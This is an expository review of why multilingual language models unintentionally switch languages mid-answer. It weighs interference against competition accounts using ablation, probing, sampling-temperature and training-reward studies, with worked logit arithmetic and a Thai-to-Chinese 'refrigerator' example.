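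Nie tracked the target language through predicted tokens rather than features. In faulty answers, target-language tokens did not show their usual late rise. But a gain for English leaves less room for German, both among the ten most probable tokens and in their probabilities, so the results would look similar if German had its normal strength and English was unusually strong. Features do not share a fixed total, so a Thai feature and a Chinese feature can both be high at once.

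Averaged over the ten languages that Nie reports, the neuron edit raised the total probability of target-language tokens among the ten most likely tokens from 24.5% to 36.8%. For Turkish, this probability fell from 29.5% to 23.5%, but the share of lines in Turkish rose from 37.6% to 57.3%. The edit seems to have worked in that case by weakening English more than it weakened Turkish.

The rise in the Chinese pre-activation that Deng and colleagues plotted could even come from Thai weakening, with no increase in Chinese. The autoencoder computes a pre-activation as a weighted sum over the residual stream, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose the Chinese feature's value is the amount of Chinese in the stream minus half the amount of Thai. With 1 unit of Chinese and 8 of Thai, the value is 1 − 4 = −3. If Thai drops to 4 units, the value rises to −1, although the amount of Chinese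 hasn't changed.

This possibility matters because they deliberately included negative values. It is also plausible, since Yanuka and colleagues found that moving a speech model's internal state towards one language moved it away from another. Researchers could first check this by plotting the Thai feature in the same answers. They could also reduce the Thai direction in ordinary Thai answers and see whether the Chinese pre-activation rises by itself.

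Training that strengthened the target language's features gave mixed results. In Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening the Arabic features lowered the rate of Arabic-to-Chinese switches from 1.04% to 0.26%, but in Gemma-2-2B the same method raised it from 1.14% to 1.31%. Strengthening the Thai features left the rate of Thai-to-Chinese switches at 0.43% in Gemma-2-2B and raised it from 0.35% to 0.44% in Qwen3-1.7B. The rates differ by multiples of about 0.09 points, which suggests roughly 1,150 answers per setting. The Thai increase in Qwen3-1.7B would then be one additional switch. Only the Arabic improvement in Qwen3-1.7B, from about 12 switches to three, is large enough to take seriously.

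### What raises the Chinese feature?

Given the rise before the switch and the effect of the ablation, the Chinese direction probably helps produce the scores of Chinese words in the five models. This fits competition but also interference, because a shared unit could be driving both the Chinese feature in the final layer and any Chinese features in earlier layers.

Researchers could test this directly by ablating candidate units in earlier layers and measuring the effect on the Chinese feature instead of on the word. They would check whether the feature still rose at the last token before the switch. If removing shared units flattened the rise and removing earlier Chinese features did not, the source would be interference. The opposite result would favour competition, at least as far back as those layers.

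### Why a successful repair does not identify the cause

Lowering the score of Chinese words can prevent a switch regardless of what raised that score. The table shows the effect of a repair that subtracts 2 from the Chinese word's logit, for each of the three causes in the earlier arithmetic. Before the repair, each cause gave the Chinese word a 26.9% chance against the Thai one.

| Cause | Thai and Chinese logits before the repair | After the repair | Chance of the Chinese word after the repair |
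|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese circuit adds 2 to the Chinese word | 6 and 5 | 6 and 3 | 4.7% |
| A shared unit adds 1 to the Thai word and 3 to the Chinese word | 7 and 6 | 7 and 4 | 4.7% |
| Weak language control takes 2 from the Thai word | 4 and 3 | 4 and 1 | 4.7% |

The repair works equally well in all three cases, although only the first involves a Chinese circuit that had become too strong. Someone who looked only at the switching rate couldn't tell the three cases apart.

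One of the comparison methods that Deng and colleagues tested does not use features. It penalises the model during fine-tuning for giving probability to any token of the unintended language. This reduced switching in 28 of the 30 settings and more than halved it in eight. In Qwen3-1.7B, switches into Korean fell from 0.36% to 0.06% with the larger training set. These reductions do not show that models switch because they lack such a penalty.

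SASFT did better than the token penalty in all 30 settings. This is some evidence that the language features are a good place to intervene, and perhaps that they are closer to the source of the error. But the two penalties could differ in strength as well as in where they act, and fine-tuning can also change parts of the model that neither penalty targets. Another comparison method, reinforcement learning with a reward for words in the right language, was much less reliable. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's switches into Chinese from 1.16% to 0.52% with the larger set, but raised its switches into Korean from 0.37% to 0.95% with the smaller one. Its failures are no better evidence about the cause than the other methods' successes, since a method can fail simply because training included too few switches to learn from.

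A repair is better evidence about the cause if it restores the model's ordinary state as well as the right word. Without a disturbance, the Thai and Chinese words in the table would have logits of 6 and 3. Lowering the Chinese word's logit restores both values only in the first case. If a shared unit was responsible, the Thai word's logit remains one point too high, and if language control was weak, it remains two points too low.

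## Is the competition between two languages, or between language control and meaning?

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes unintended code-switching to competition between language control and meaning, in which the representation of what the answer is about gains influence at the expense of language control. The researchers reduced switching by fine-tuning a very small set of language-related neurons, leaving most of the model unchanged.

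The paper's public summary doesn't name the models or languages. It also doesn't explain how the researchers found the neurons, which interventions they tried or how much the fine-tuning helped. Without these details, we can describe the paper's account but can't judge it.

If the two languages compete, the Chinese circuit has to become stronger relative to the Thai one before the model writes 冰箱. In the ICML account, this isn't necessary, because the model writes whichever word for "refrigerator" is most available once control over Thai weakens.

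The fine-tuning result fits both explanations. If the small set consists of Thai neurons, tuning them might have made the Thai circuit strong enough to override the other language's circuit. The result would favour the ICML account more clearly if the same neurons kept answers in Thai, Arabic and Spanish, because they would then be unlikely to belong to a single language's circuit.

### How could meaning weaken language control?

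Suppose a word's logit is a sum of contributions. Meaning adds 5 to the logit of every word for "refrigerator" in any language. Language control adds 4 to the Thai word only. The Chinese word gets an extra 1 because it was common in the training text. The Thai word then has a logit of 9 and the Chinese word 6, so the Chinese word has a 4.7% chance if the choice is only between these two.

If the contribution of meaning rises from 5 to 8, the logits become 12 and 9, and the chance of a switch is still 4.7%. A stronger representation of "refrigerator" makes both words for it more likely relative to the words for "cupboard", but it doesn't favour Chinese over Thai. The account therefore needs a mechanism by which stronger meaning weakens control. With meaning at 5, if control falls from 4 to 1, both words have a logit of 6 and the chance of a switch is 50%.

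The rescaling step before the logits could provide such a link. Many models scale the residual stream to a standard size there, so enlarging the meaning part shrinks the rest. Suppose the meaning and language parts are at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the meaning part doubles to 6, the total becomes √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.21, and scaling it back to 5 shrinks the language part from 4 to 2.77. If the Chinese word keeps its advantage of 1, the gap between the two words falls from 3 to 1.77, and the chance of a switch rises from 4.7% to about 14.5%.

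A meaning unit could also directly suppress language units in a later layer. Researchers could look for either link by strengthening meaning units in ordinary Thai answers and measuring how much the language units still contribute to the logits.

### Separate routes for language and meaning

The account assumes that models handle language and meaning at least partly separately. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* provides the most detailed evidence for this. The researchers trained small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of its activity across the five languages, so a feature active in only one language scored 0.

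Entropy was fairly low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, so the middle layers relied mostly on shared features. The pattern did not depend on English, since it also appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, where entropy peaked in layers 5 and 6. Llama-3.2-1B showed the pattern too, but models with only four layers did not, so it may require a deeper model.

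Near the output, the researchers found a small number of features that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. These late features drew much of their input from early-layer features and from the input tokens. This suggests that meaning travels through the shared middle layers, while a separate route carries the identity of the language from the early layers to the late ones. If the language route weakened partway through an answer, the meaning could still reach the output intact.

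To test the late features, the researchers used prompts in several languages, such as an unfinished sentence about the four seasons. They set one language's late features to zero and added another language's, using values from the translated prompt. The answer in the new language rose substantially in the ranking of possible next words, but making it the top prediction usually required changing other features too or searching for the right strength. The late features therefore strongly influence the output language in these models but don't fully determine it.

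Tezuka and Inoue (2025) describe a similar division of labour in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*. They identify neurons in the feed-forward networks that move a model's internal state between regions for particular languages and a shared region for meaning. Type-1 neurons move the state into the shared region, and Type-2 neurons move it out towards the output language. Most Type-2 neurons are language-specific, while most Type-1 neurons are not. Tezuka and Inoue think it highly likely that some of the language-specific neurons in earlier studies were Type-2 neurons.

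In the rice answer, if the Type-2 neurons for Thai were weak, the model would represent the idea of a refrigerator but not favour the Thai word strongly enough. This would be both a loss of language control and a weakness in the Thai circuit, which a Chinese circuit of ordinary strength could then outweigh. If language control is just the sum of each language's own output neurons, the two forms of competition are hard to tell apart.

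Related languages sometimes share transfer neurons. If a neuron that moves the state towards both Spanish and Portuguese made a Portuguese word more likely in a Spanish answer, that would be interference, because the two languages share the neuron.

### Changing the language along one direction

*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* looks for a single direction in a model's internal state that represents language. The researchers give the model sentences and their translations, then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which its internal states vary most. A sentence and its translation mean the same thing, so the main difference between their internal states should be the language.

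A single direction identified the language of a text with 95% to 99% accuracy. To test whether the model also uses this direction when it writes, the researchers steered the model along it. This reduced next-token distributional divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, by up to 55% across several language pairs. In texts that Llama-3.2 generated, the Code-Switching Index, which measures how much a text mixes languages, fell by 63% to 99% across four language pairs.

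These figures support the idea that language occupies a small part of the model's state that can be adjusted separately. They fit competition between two languages equally well, because shifting the state along a direction that separates Thai from Chinese moves it towards one language and away from the other. Where the two languages use different scripts, the direction may partly represent the script.

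*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2026) finds something similar in individual dimensions, the numbers that make up a model's internal state. A few dimensions, in the same positions from the intermediate layers to the last, seem to control the transition into the output language. The researchers needed as few as 50 sentences to find them. Changing these dimensions switched the output language while preserving the content.

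Other interventions have changed the content. Researchers who overrode language neurons to force a different output language found that the meaning of the text changed too. Often the language didn't switch, because words in the desired language became more probable without becoming the most probable. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the Hindi neurons that were still selected after word shuffling, the model drifted off topic as it changed language. In another example from their ablations, Hindi text about 49 games for a club gave way to English text about a 49-year-old Spaniard in the first team, which kept the sporting theme and the number but not the original statement.

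Language and meaning are therefore partly separable, and how much depends on where and how researchers intervene. Partial separation is enough for the ICML account, which requires the two processes to interact.

### Spanish neurons that produced English text

All of these interventions change the language side of the model. If the ICML account is right, strengthening meaning alone can also change the language the model uses. A 2025 experiment comes close to testing this. The researchers followed multilingual models through pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text, and looked for neurons that indicate a particular concept. As training went on, certain neurons became increasingly reliable indicators of the same concept in several languages.

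Once a model had begun to generalise across languages in this way, the researchers used Spanish text to identify a concept's neurons, then manipulated those neurons to guide the model's writing. The model wrote coherent text about the concept in English rather than Spanish.

This result bears directly on the ICML account because the researchers acted on neurons for a concept that they had found in Spanish, and the model expressed the concept in a language other than Spanish. The text was coherent, so it is unlikely that the intervention had simply damaged the model.

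The same result could be a case of interference, however. If a concept neuron shared by Spanish and English supports the English word more strongly, it can cause the switch by itself, even with language control at full strength. In the ICML account, the neuron would support both words about equally, and English would appear because language control was too weak to keep the output in Spanish. The text alone is compatible with both explanations, so researchers would have to measure what the strengthened neurons contributed to each word's logit to decide between them.

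It also matters whether the model had a reason to write Spanish, since without one it may use English by default. A more direct test would start partway through a Spanish answer and strengthen the concept neurons in small steps. If the contribution of the Spanish units fell before the first English word appeared, meaning would have weakened language control, as the account claims.

### Is the shared space English?

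The result raises the question of whether the shared space for meaning is neutral between languages. Several studies suggest that models trained mainly on English pass through an English-like stage before they write in another language. If so, the apparent competition between language control and meaning could be competition between that language and English.

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examines whether this internal language is real or a product of the probe, the method researchers use to detect it. The paper compares two kinds of probe in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

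Decoding probes convert an intermediate state into words. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the internal state h after some layer, normalises it and applies the conversion that the model itself uses only after the last layer:

p = softmax(W_U h)

W_U is the conversion matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. If most of the probability in p falls on English words, the probe labels the state as English. This assumes that the final conversion is also valid for a state from the middle of the model. The tuned lens, which Nie used, first applies a correction trained separately for each layer.

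Representation probes use a model's internal states rather than the words. Bayazit and colleagues collected internal states for texts in each language and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each language as a cloud of points. The mixture model then gives a new state a probability for each language based on how closely the state resembles that language's cloud.

The probes often gave different results for the same state. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the logit lens gave English far more probability than the representation probe did. In models such as Llama-3.1, the representation probe already favoured the language of the question in the third quarter of the layers, while the logit lens still showed a large share of English. The tuned lens also favoured the language of the question, but it learns to predict the model's final state, so its results for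 earlier layers may partly reflect the eventual output language.

The English signal comes at least partly from the models, because it varies between them when the probe stays the same. In translations between languages other than English, Llama-2-7B often gave the English word a fairly high probability. Aya-23-8B, which was trained on more balanced text, did so less, and Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three, did so least. Instruction tuning had little effect on the estimates, although the researchers had expected it to push them towards English.

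Bayazit and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B through training. The two kinds of probe seldom agreed on the dominant language at any stage, especially in Apertus. The researchers conclude that each kind reveals a different aspect of processing. A state can lie close to the cluster of Thai states and still convert most readily into English words. There is no independent record of a model's "true" internal language, so comparing the probes can't show which kind is right. The models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test interventions or unintended switches.

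### Which results depend on the probe?

Nie's layer-by-layer account of language confusion depends on the tuned lens. If the lens biases its estimates for earlier layers toward the model's eventual output, it could have exaggerated two late-layer patterns: the lead of English in faulty answers, where the next token was the unintended English one, and the rise of the target language in correct answers. This bias is less likely to have created the English lead in the early and middle layers of correct answers, because it would have favored the target language there. The success of Nie's token replacements and neuron edits doesn't depend on the lens.

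Tamo used the logit lens to estimate the probability of each language at each layer. By that measure, Qwen's early and middle layers favoured English, but Bloom, another multilingual model, showed no such bias. In the same study, Tamo compared internal states directly and found similarity between languages in the middle layers, a result that doesn't depend on the logit lens. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* also relies on the logit lens for its claim that Aya-23 passes through related languages when it translates, but not for its comparison of active neurons.

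Tezuka and Inoue start from the view that middle layers reason in an English-centred space, which is based partly on evidence from decoding probes. But the neurons that move a state between regions could exist even if the shared region weren't English. The transcoder study used a version of the logit lens only to list which words certain features promote, so its entropy curves and its changes to the output language don't depend on that list.

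The objection therefore weakens the claim that meaning is in English more than it weakens the evidence that language and meaning are partly separate. If language control competes with meaning, an English word in a German answer could still come either from a language-neutral representation that lacked language control or from one that already favoured English.

### What would separate the two forms of competition?

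To decide between the two explanations, researchers need to see whether a switch requires one particular language's circuit to become more active, or only a loss of control, after which the model produces the most available word. The table continues the earlier arithmetic and adds the English word "refrigerator", with a logit of 5.5. It compares a Chinese circuit that adds 4 to the Chinese word's logit with a loss of control that subtracts 4 from the Thai word's logit. The last column shows the result if researchers then subtract 4 from the Chinese word's logit.

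| | Logits for Thai, Chinese, English | Probabilities for Thai, Chinese, English | Probabilities after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thai answer | 9, 6, 5.5 | 92.6%, 4.6%, 2.8% | Not applied |
| Chinese circuit rises | 9, 10, 5.5 | 26.7%, 72.5%, 0.8% | 92.6%, 4.6%, 2.8% |
| Language control fails | 5, 6, 5.5 | 18.6%, 50.6%, 30.7% | 37.1%, 1.8%, 61.1% |

The Chinese word becomes the most likely one in both cases. Subtraction restores the Thai word if the Chinese circuit caused the switch, but mostly replaces one wrong language with another if language control failed.

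The ablation by Deng and colleagues could have shown this, but the code-switching ratio counts only one unintended language at a time, so an answer in which an English word replaced the Chinese one would have counted as repaired. The experiment could easily be extended to record the language of every replacement word. Deng and colleagues also found that the Chinese feature rises before a switch, which favours competition between languages unless a loss of Thai causes the rise.

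Some researchers have deliberately weakened a language in a model to see what replaces it. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) progressively switched off language neurons and found "fallback" mechanisms, by which the model settles on another language. Tang and colleagues' model likewise switched to Traditional Chinese and English when it lost its Simplified Chinese neurons, and in the ablations by Verma and colleagues, text sometimes switched to Bengali. Losing one language's units can therefore be enough to make a model switch to another, at least when researchers cause the loss. The output doesn't show whether the replacement language's own units also became more active.

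Spontaneous errors are weaker evidence. *OLA* (2026), a study of how models respond to prompts that mix Korean and English, describes answers that suddenly include words in Chinese or in Cyrillic script but keep a consistent meaning. Qwen 2.5 did this more than the other models. If the languages active in the prompt were competing, we would expect slips between Korean and English. A word with the right meaning in an apparently random third language looks more like a failure of control. So does the short GPT-4.1 label that the developer complained about, which mixed five unrequested languages, because increased activity in any single language's circuit would not produce such a mixture. But these are observations of outputs, and several circuits could have become more active in turn.

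A slip into English may not require a rise. The transcoder study found that dominant languages have fewer features that are active on most of their tokens, and it suggests that English serves as a default that needs little explicit support. Llama3-8B's tendency to answer German prompts in English would then be consistent with a loss of language control. Llama-3.1-8B also learned mainly from English, so a slip from Thai into Chinese is harder to explain this way, because the English word would usually be more available than the Chinese one.

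Researchers could check availability word by word without identifying any circuits. They would take Thai answers that stayed in Thai, find where the model wrote the Thai word for refrigerator, and list the next most probable words for the same thing. If the Chinese word, 冰箱, usually comes second, a loss of control would be enough to produce it. If "refrigerator" usually comes second and 冰箱 far below it, a uniform loss of control should produce mostly English, so a switch to Chinese would mean that something had made Chinese in particular more probable.

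## Can training or sampling explain switching without either account?

If the Chinese word 冰箱 is usually the second most probable word when a Thai answer needs "refrigerator", a model that picks its words partly at random will sometimes write it. Training may be why it ranks so high. Both explanations can be given without referring to interference or competition, so they can look like alternatives to those two accounts.

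Training can explain why a model is prone to switching. It fixes the parameters before the model receives a prompt, and during the answer those parameters affect the output only through the units that raise and lower logits. Interference and competition are both claims about these units, so training can lead to either one but isn't an alternative explanation to them. Sampling is the step after the logits are computed, when the model picks a token. It can explain why only one of two answers with identical internal states switches to Chinese, but not why the Chinese word was as probable as it was.

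### Switching by chance

Suppose a model answering in Thai has an independent 2% chance of sampling an unintended word at each of 50 positions. The chance that no unintended word appears is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. About 64% of answers would therefore contain at least one, even though no circuit is stronger in those answers than in the rest.

Deng and colleagues measured much lower rates. A model that switches in 0.5% of its answers would need only about a 0.01% probability of switching at each of the 50 positions. Real draws are not independent, because a Chinese word in the answer makes further Chinese words more likely.

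The chance of a switch also varies by position, which affects how to read the evidence from inside models. Suppose an unintended Chinese word has a probability of 0.01% at each of 99 positions and 5% at one other. About five in six switches will happen at that one position. The rise that Deng and colleagues found in the Chinese feature could therefore mark a position where a switch is more likely, with random sampling determining which answers switch there.

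A setting called temperature controls how random sampling is. The model divides every logit by the temperature, T, before converting them to probabilities. With logits of 6 for the Thai word and 3 for the Chinese one, the Chinese word has a 4.7% chance at T = 1 but only 0.0045% at T = 0.3. At T = 0 the model always takes the top token.

If the Chinese word has a higher logit than the Thai word, lowering the temperature makes a switch to Chinese more likely. With logits of 5 for Thai and 6 for Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rises from 73.1% at T = 1 to 96.6% at T = 0.3. Varying the temperature can therefore help distinguish switches where the wrong word had the higher score from those where sampling happened to pick a lower-scoring word.

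### Flat distributions at the switch point

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, which Nie later used. It has 2,600 prompts to be answered in the language they are written in, and 4,500 English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. The models tested in the paper date from 2024 or earlier.

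To see when switches happen, the researchers examined 15 Chinese answers from Command R, a model made by their employer, Cohere. Five contained English, with nine switch points among 1,500 tokens. At each token they measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when probability is spread over more candidates. They also measured the size of the nucleus, the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 75%. The model sampled only from this set.

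Entropy averaged 1.228 at the switch points and 0.356 elsewhere. The nucleus averaged 3.56 tokens at the switch points and 1.61 elsewhere. In one answer, the English word "called" was the third most likely candidate but had a 22% chance of being sampled from the nucleus. Over whole answers, average entropy was almost the same in those with English (0.353) and those without it (0.365), so the higher entropy was local to the switch points.

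Nine switch points are very few, and some of the flatness is unavoidable because a third-ranked word can be drawn only where the nucleus has at least three members. Entropy can also be high where several Chinese synonyms fit equally well, and choosing among them poses no risk of a switch to English. Comparing the switch points with equally flat positions where the model stayed in Chinese would be more informative.

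The temperature results are stronger evidence that chance matters. In six languages with non-Latin scripts, an average of 97.2% of Command R's answers had no stray English word at T = 0, compared with 86.5% at T = 1. These figures leave out answers with whole lines in the wrong language. For Chinese the share fell from 95.9% to 74.7%, but for Arabic only from 97.6% to 95.9%. Chance thus accounts for most of the stray English words at T = 1, but it can't account for the 2.8% of answers that had one at T = 0.

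Another decoding method, beam search, follows several candidate answers at once and keeps the most probable. Following more candidates reduced stray words when the prompt and answer were in the same language. But when an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, the share of answers with every line in the right language fell from 74.1% to 68.4% as the number of candidates rose from one to ten. Since following more candidates favours answers with a higher overall probability, the answers in the wrong language probably had the higher probability in many of these cases.

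A later study, *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025), found frequent switching without random sampling. The researchers gave QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, 500 maths problems in Chinese and had it always choose the most probable next token. The model switched between Chinese and English in 77.4% of its answers.

Even when sampling picks the stray word by chance, something else has to make that word likely enough to be picked. The sampling rule is the same for every token, so it can't explain why Command R's stray words were English rather than Russian, or why the probabilities flattened at one word and not the next.

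### Fine-tuning mostly on English

Llama 3 70B Instruct wrote every line in the language of the prompt in 46.0% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct did so in 99.0% with the same sampling settings. Sampling can't explain a gap that large. Marchisio and colleagues suspected that the older Llama models had learned to follow instructions mostly from English examples. Llama 2 70B passed this line-level test in 98.5% of its answers in six languages before instruction tuning, and in only 6.0% afterwards.

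They tested the idea by fine-tuning the base version of Command R in different ways. The table shows the results when the prompt and answer were in the same language. The last column again covers only answers with no line in the wrong language.

| Training of Command R's base version | Answers with every line in the right language | Answers without stray words |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.2% | 98.7% |
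| English examples | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English examples, then English preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Examples that were 90% English and 10% multilingual | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| The same, then half-multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% |

Preference tuning trains a model to give answers that people or other models rate more highly. English-only training made the model more prone to answer in English, and including a small share of other languages nearly eliminated whole lines in English. But even the multilingual versions produced more stray words than the base version. The training data that keeps a model in the right language from line to line may therefore not prevent single-word slips.

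The experiment doesn't show which units changed. English examples could have strengthened units that promote English words, or weakened the control that keeps an answer in Thai. Nie's neuron edits in Llama3-8B suggest that a small part of the model accounts for some of the effect of multilingual training. English fine-tuning could explain slips into English, but it doesn't explain a slip from Thai into Chinese, or why the slip would happen at "refrigerator" in particular.

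### When only the final answer earns a reward

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem repeatedly and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model isn't penalized for the language of its working.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes a model trained this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero earned rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. For each question it produced 16 attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward rᵢ with the others:

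Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes an attempt more probable if its Aᵢ is positive and less probable if its Aᵢ is negative. A correct attempt that mixes Chinese and English gets the same Aᵢ as a correct attempt in Chinese alone.

Training can even favour mixing. Suppose six of eight mixed-language attempts are correct, but only four of eight Chinese-only attempts are. Ignoring the format reward, the mixed attempts have an average advantage of +0.26 and the others −0.26, so mixing becomes more common. This can happen even if mixing caused none of the correct answers, because the reward applies to the whole attempt. For example, if longer reasoning is more accurate and also contains more mixing, training will increase both length and mixing.

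DeepSeek-R1-Zero did mix English and Chinese, which *DeepSeek-R1* attributes to a base model trained on several languages, especially those two. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a language-consistency reward:

R_language = words in the target language / all words

Suppose four attempts are all correct, but one has 5% of its words in another language. If a correct answer earns 1, the rewards are 2, 2, 2 and 1.95. The formula gives the mixed attempt −1.73 and the others +0.58, because it magnifies small differences when everything else is equal. If one of the three unmixed attempts is wrong, its reward falls to 1 and the mixed attempt gets +0.50, because correctness then outweighs the penalty for mixing.

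The developers tested the reward on a smaller model with about 7 billion parameters. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The model trained with the reward had comparable maths results and slightly worse coding results. Because the two runs differed in the reward, this is good evidence that rewards affect how prone a model is to mixing languages.

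### Comparing models at different stages of training

Li and colleagues compared the Qwen and DeepSeek models at different stages. All the models solved the Chinese maths problems and always took the most probable token.

| Model | Main training after pre-training | Answers with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.23% |
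| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Also rewards for correct answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers and format | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, with the language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

The Qwen models fit the idea that rewards for correct answers encourage mixing, but the DeepSeek models fit it less well. DeepSeek-R1 switched in more answers than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, despite the language reward. But R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language, and the reward measures the share of words rather than the number of switches. Li and colleagues suggest that always taking the top token may also have changed the result. They call their conclusion about rewards preliminary because the models differ in other ways.

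The paper also reports how often a model with 1.5 billion parameters mixed languages during reinforcement learning. On a set of English maths problems, the share of mixed-language answers rose from 25% to 100% by step 1,800. These answers scored higher than single-language ones at first (0.438 compared with 0.281), so training would have favoured them. The paper calls this advantage consistent, but at step 1,200 the single-language answers scored higher, 0.611 to 0.555. The rise to 100% is also unusual, because the larger models in the table almost never mixed languages when the problems were in English.

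A model can learn to switch languages without reinforcement learning on final answers. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs mixed languages more than the models they started from, at least when the input was neither English nor Chinese. The base models that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary examples also switched occasionally.

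### Does forcing one language help?

If language mixing were only an accident that training didn't penalise, preventing it should not reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues made QwQ-32B-Preview reason only in Chinese by blocking all English tokens outside mathematical notation. Its accuracy on the 500 maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, or about 28 problems. But blocking English raised its accuracy on a set of 118 problems from the Chinese university entrance exam.

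The researchers acknowledge that blocking tokens can itself cause damage by forcing the model to continue with an unlikely word, so they also changed the language at single positions and checked whether the final answer changed. Of the 2,144 switches in the test set for the 500 problems, some of which the researchers had added themselves, about 79% made no difference, 11% helped and 10% did harm. Some switches are clearly useful, but helpful and harmful ones were almost equally common, which doesn't support the paper's description of mixing as a "strategic reasoning behavior". A small network that predicted which switches would help raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the maths problems and 2.9 on the exam.

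The effect also depends on the language. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* reports that restricting reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved results for inputs in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In those cases the restriction steered models towards languages with far more training text.

The 2026 study *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* examined 7,000 pieces of reasoning from 15 models in 18 languages. Models often quoted the prompt in its original language or translated it into a language with more training text. Prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning mostly in Chinese, while prompts in most other languages led to reasoning in English. Across more than 80,000 examples, including some from fine-tuned models, switches that used words with the right meaning were associated with correct answers, and dense switching was associated with incorrect ones.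 These associations don't show that the switches changed the answers.

A reward for correct answers doesn't explain why Thai prompts lead to Chinese and most others to English. The choice of word may explain some of QwQ-32B-Preview's switches. It wrote "undefined" in Chinese sentences about division by zero, used English for terms such as "polynomial long division", and ended Chinese answers with "Final Answer". Li and colleagues suggest that "undefined" is more precise than its Chinese equivalents. English may also be the most readily available wording for some mathematical ideas, which would fit competition with meaning. Neither suggestion shows which units favoured the English word.

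### How a first language influences grammar

Shared training could also make a model prone to switching. Issam and colleagues studied this influence in an unusually controlled experiment with 12-layer GPT-2 models. Each model trained for 64,000 steps, with English introduced at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 steps. The researchers removed mixed-language sentences from the training text, about 48 million from the Indonesian text alone.

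Researchers tested each bilingual model on 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and compared it with a model trained only on English. Pairs that only the bilingual model got right counted as positive transfer, and pairs that only the English model got right counted as negative transfer. When they kept the amounts of text the same but mixed the languages from the start, both kinds of transfer fell, especially negative transfer. The order of training can therefore affect how strongly one language influences another.

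To look for a cause inside the models, the researchers selected the 5% of units in each component that responded most reliably to grammatical sentences, 3,223 units per model. They then counted how many of these units models with different first languages shared, for all 105 language pairs. When English came later, models with similar first languages shared more of these units. When a translation preceded each English sentence, the correlation between overlap and grammatical distance reached −0.37 in the models that started learning English latest. The correlation was not significant in models that learned both languages from the start or in models trained only on English.

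These counts show that two separately trained models use the same units for English grammar. They do not show that one model uses a unit for both English and Thai, and interference would occur in such shared units.

The selected units help the models judge English grammar. In the ablation tests, zeroing them lowered accuracy on English grammar by up to about 3%, compared with less than 1% for an equal number of random units. Zeroing units active both with and without the translation lowered accuracy more than twice as much as zeroing an equal number of units active only with the translation.

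Both sentences in every pair were English, so all of this concerns interference in grammar, not in the choice of language. A Thai answer about rice also has no Chinese translation before it to trigger such interference.

Filtering out mixed sentences made the grammar results clearer, but it also removed text from which a model might learn to switch. Researchers could train matching models with and without those sentences, have both generate text freely, and count the switches. If the model trained on mixed text switched more often, they could trace whether shared units or separate language circuits raised the scores of the unintended words.
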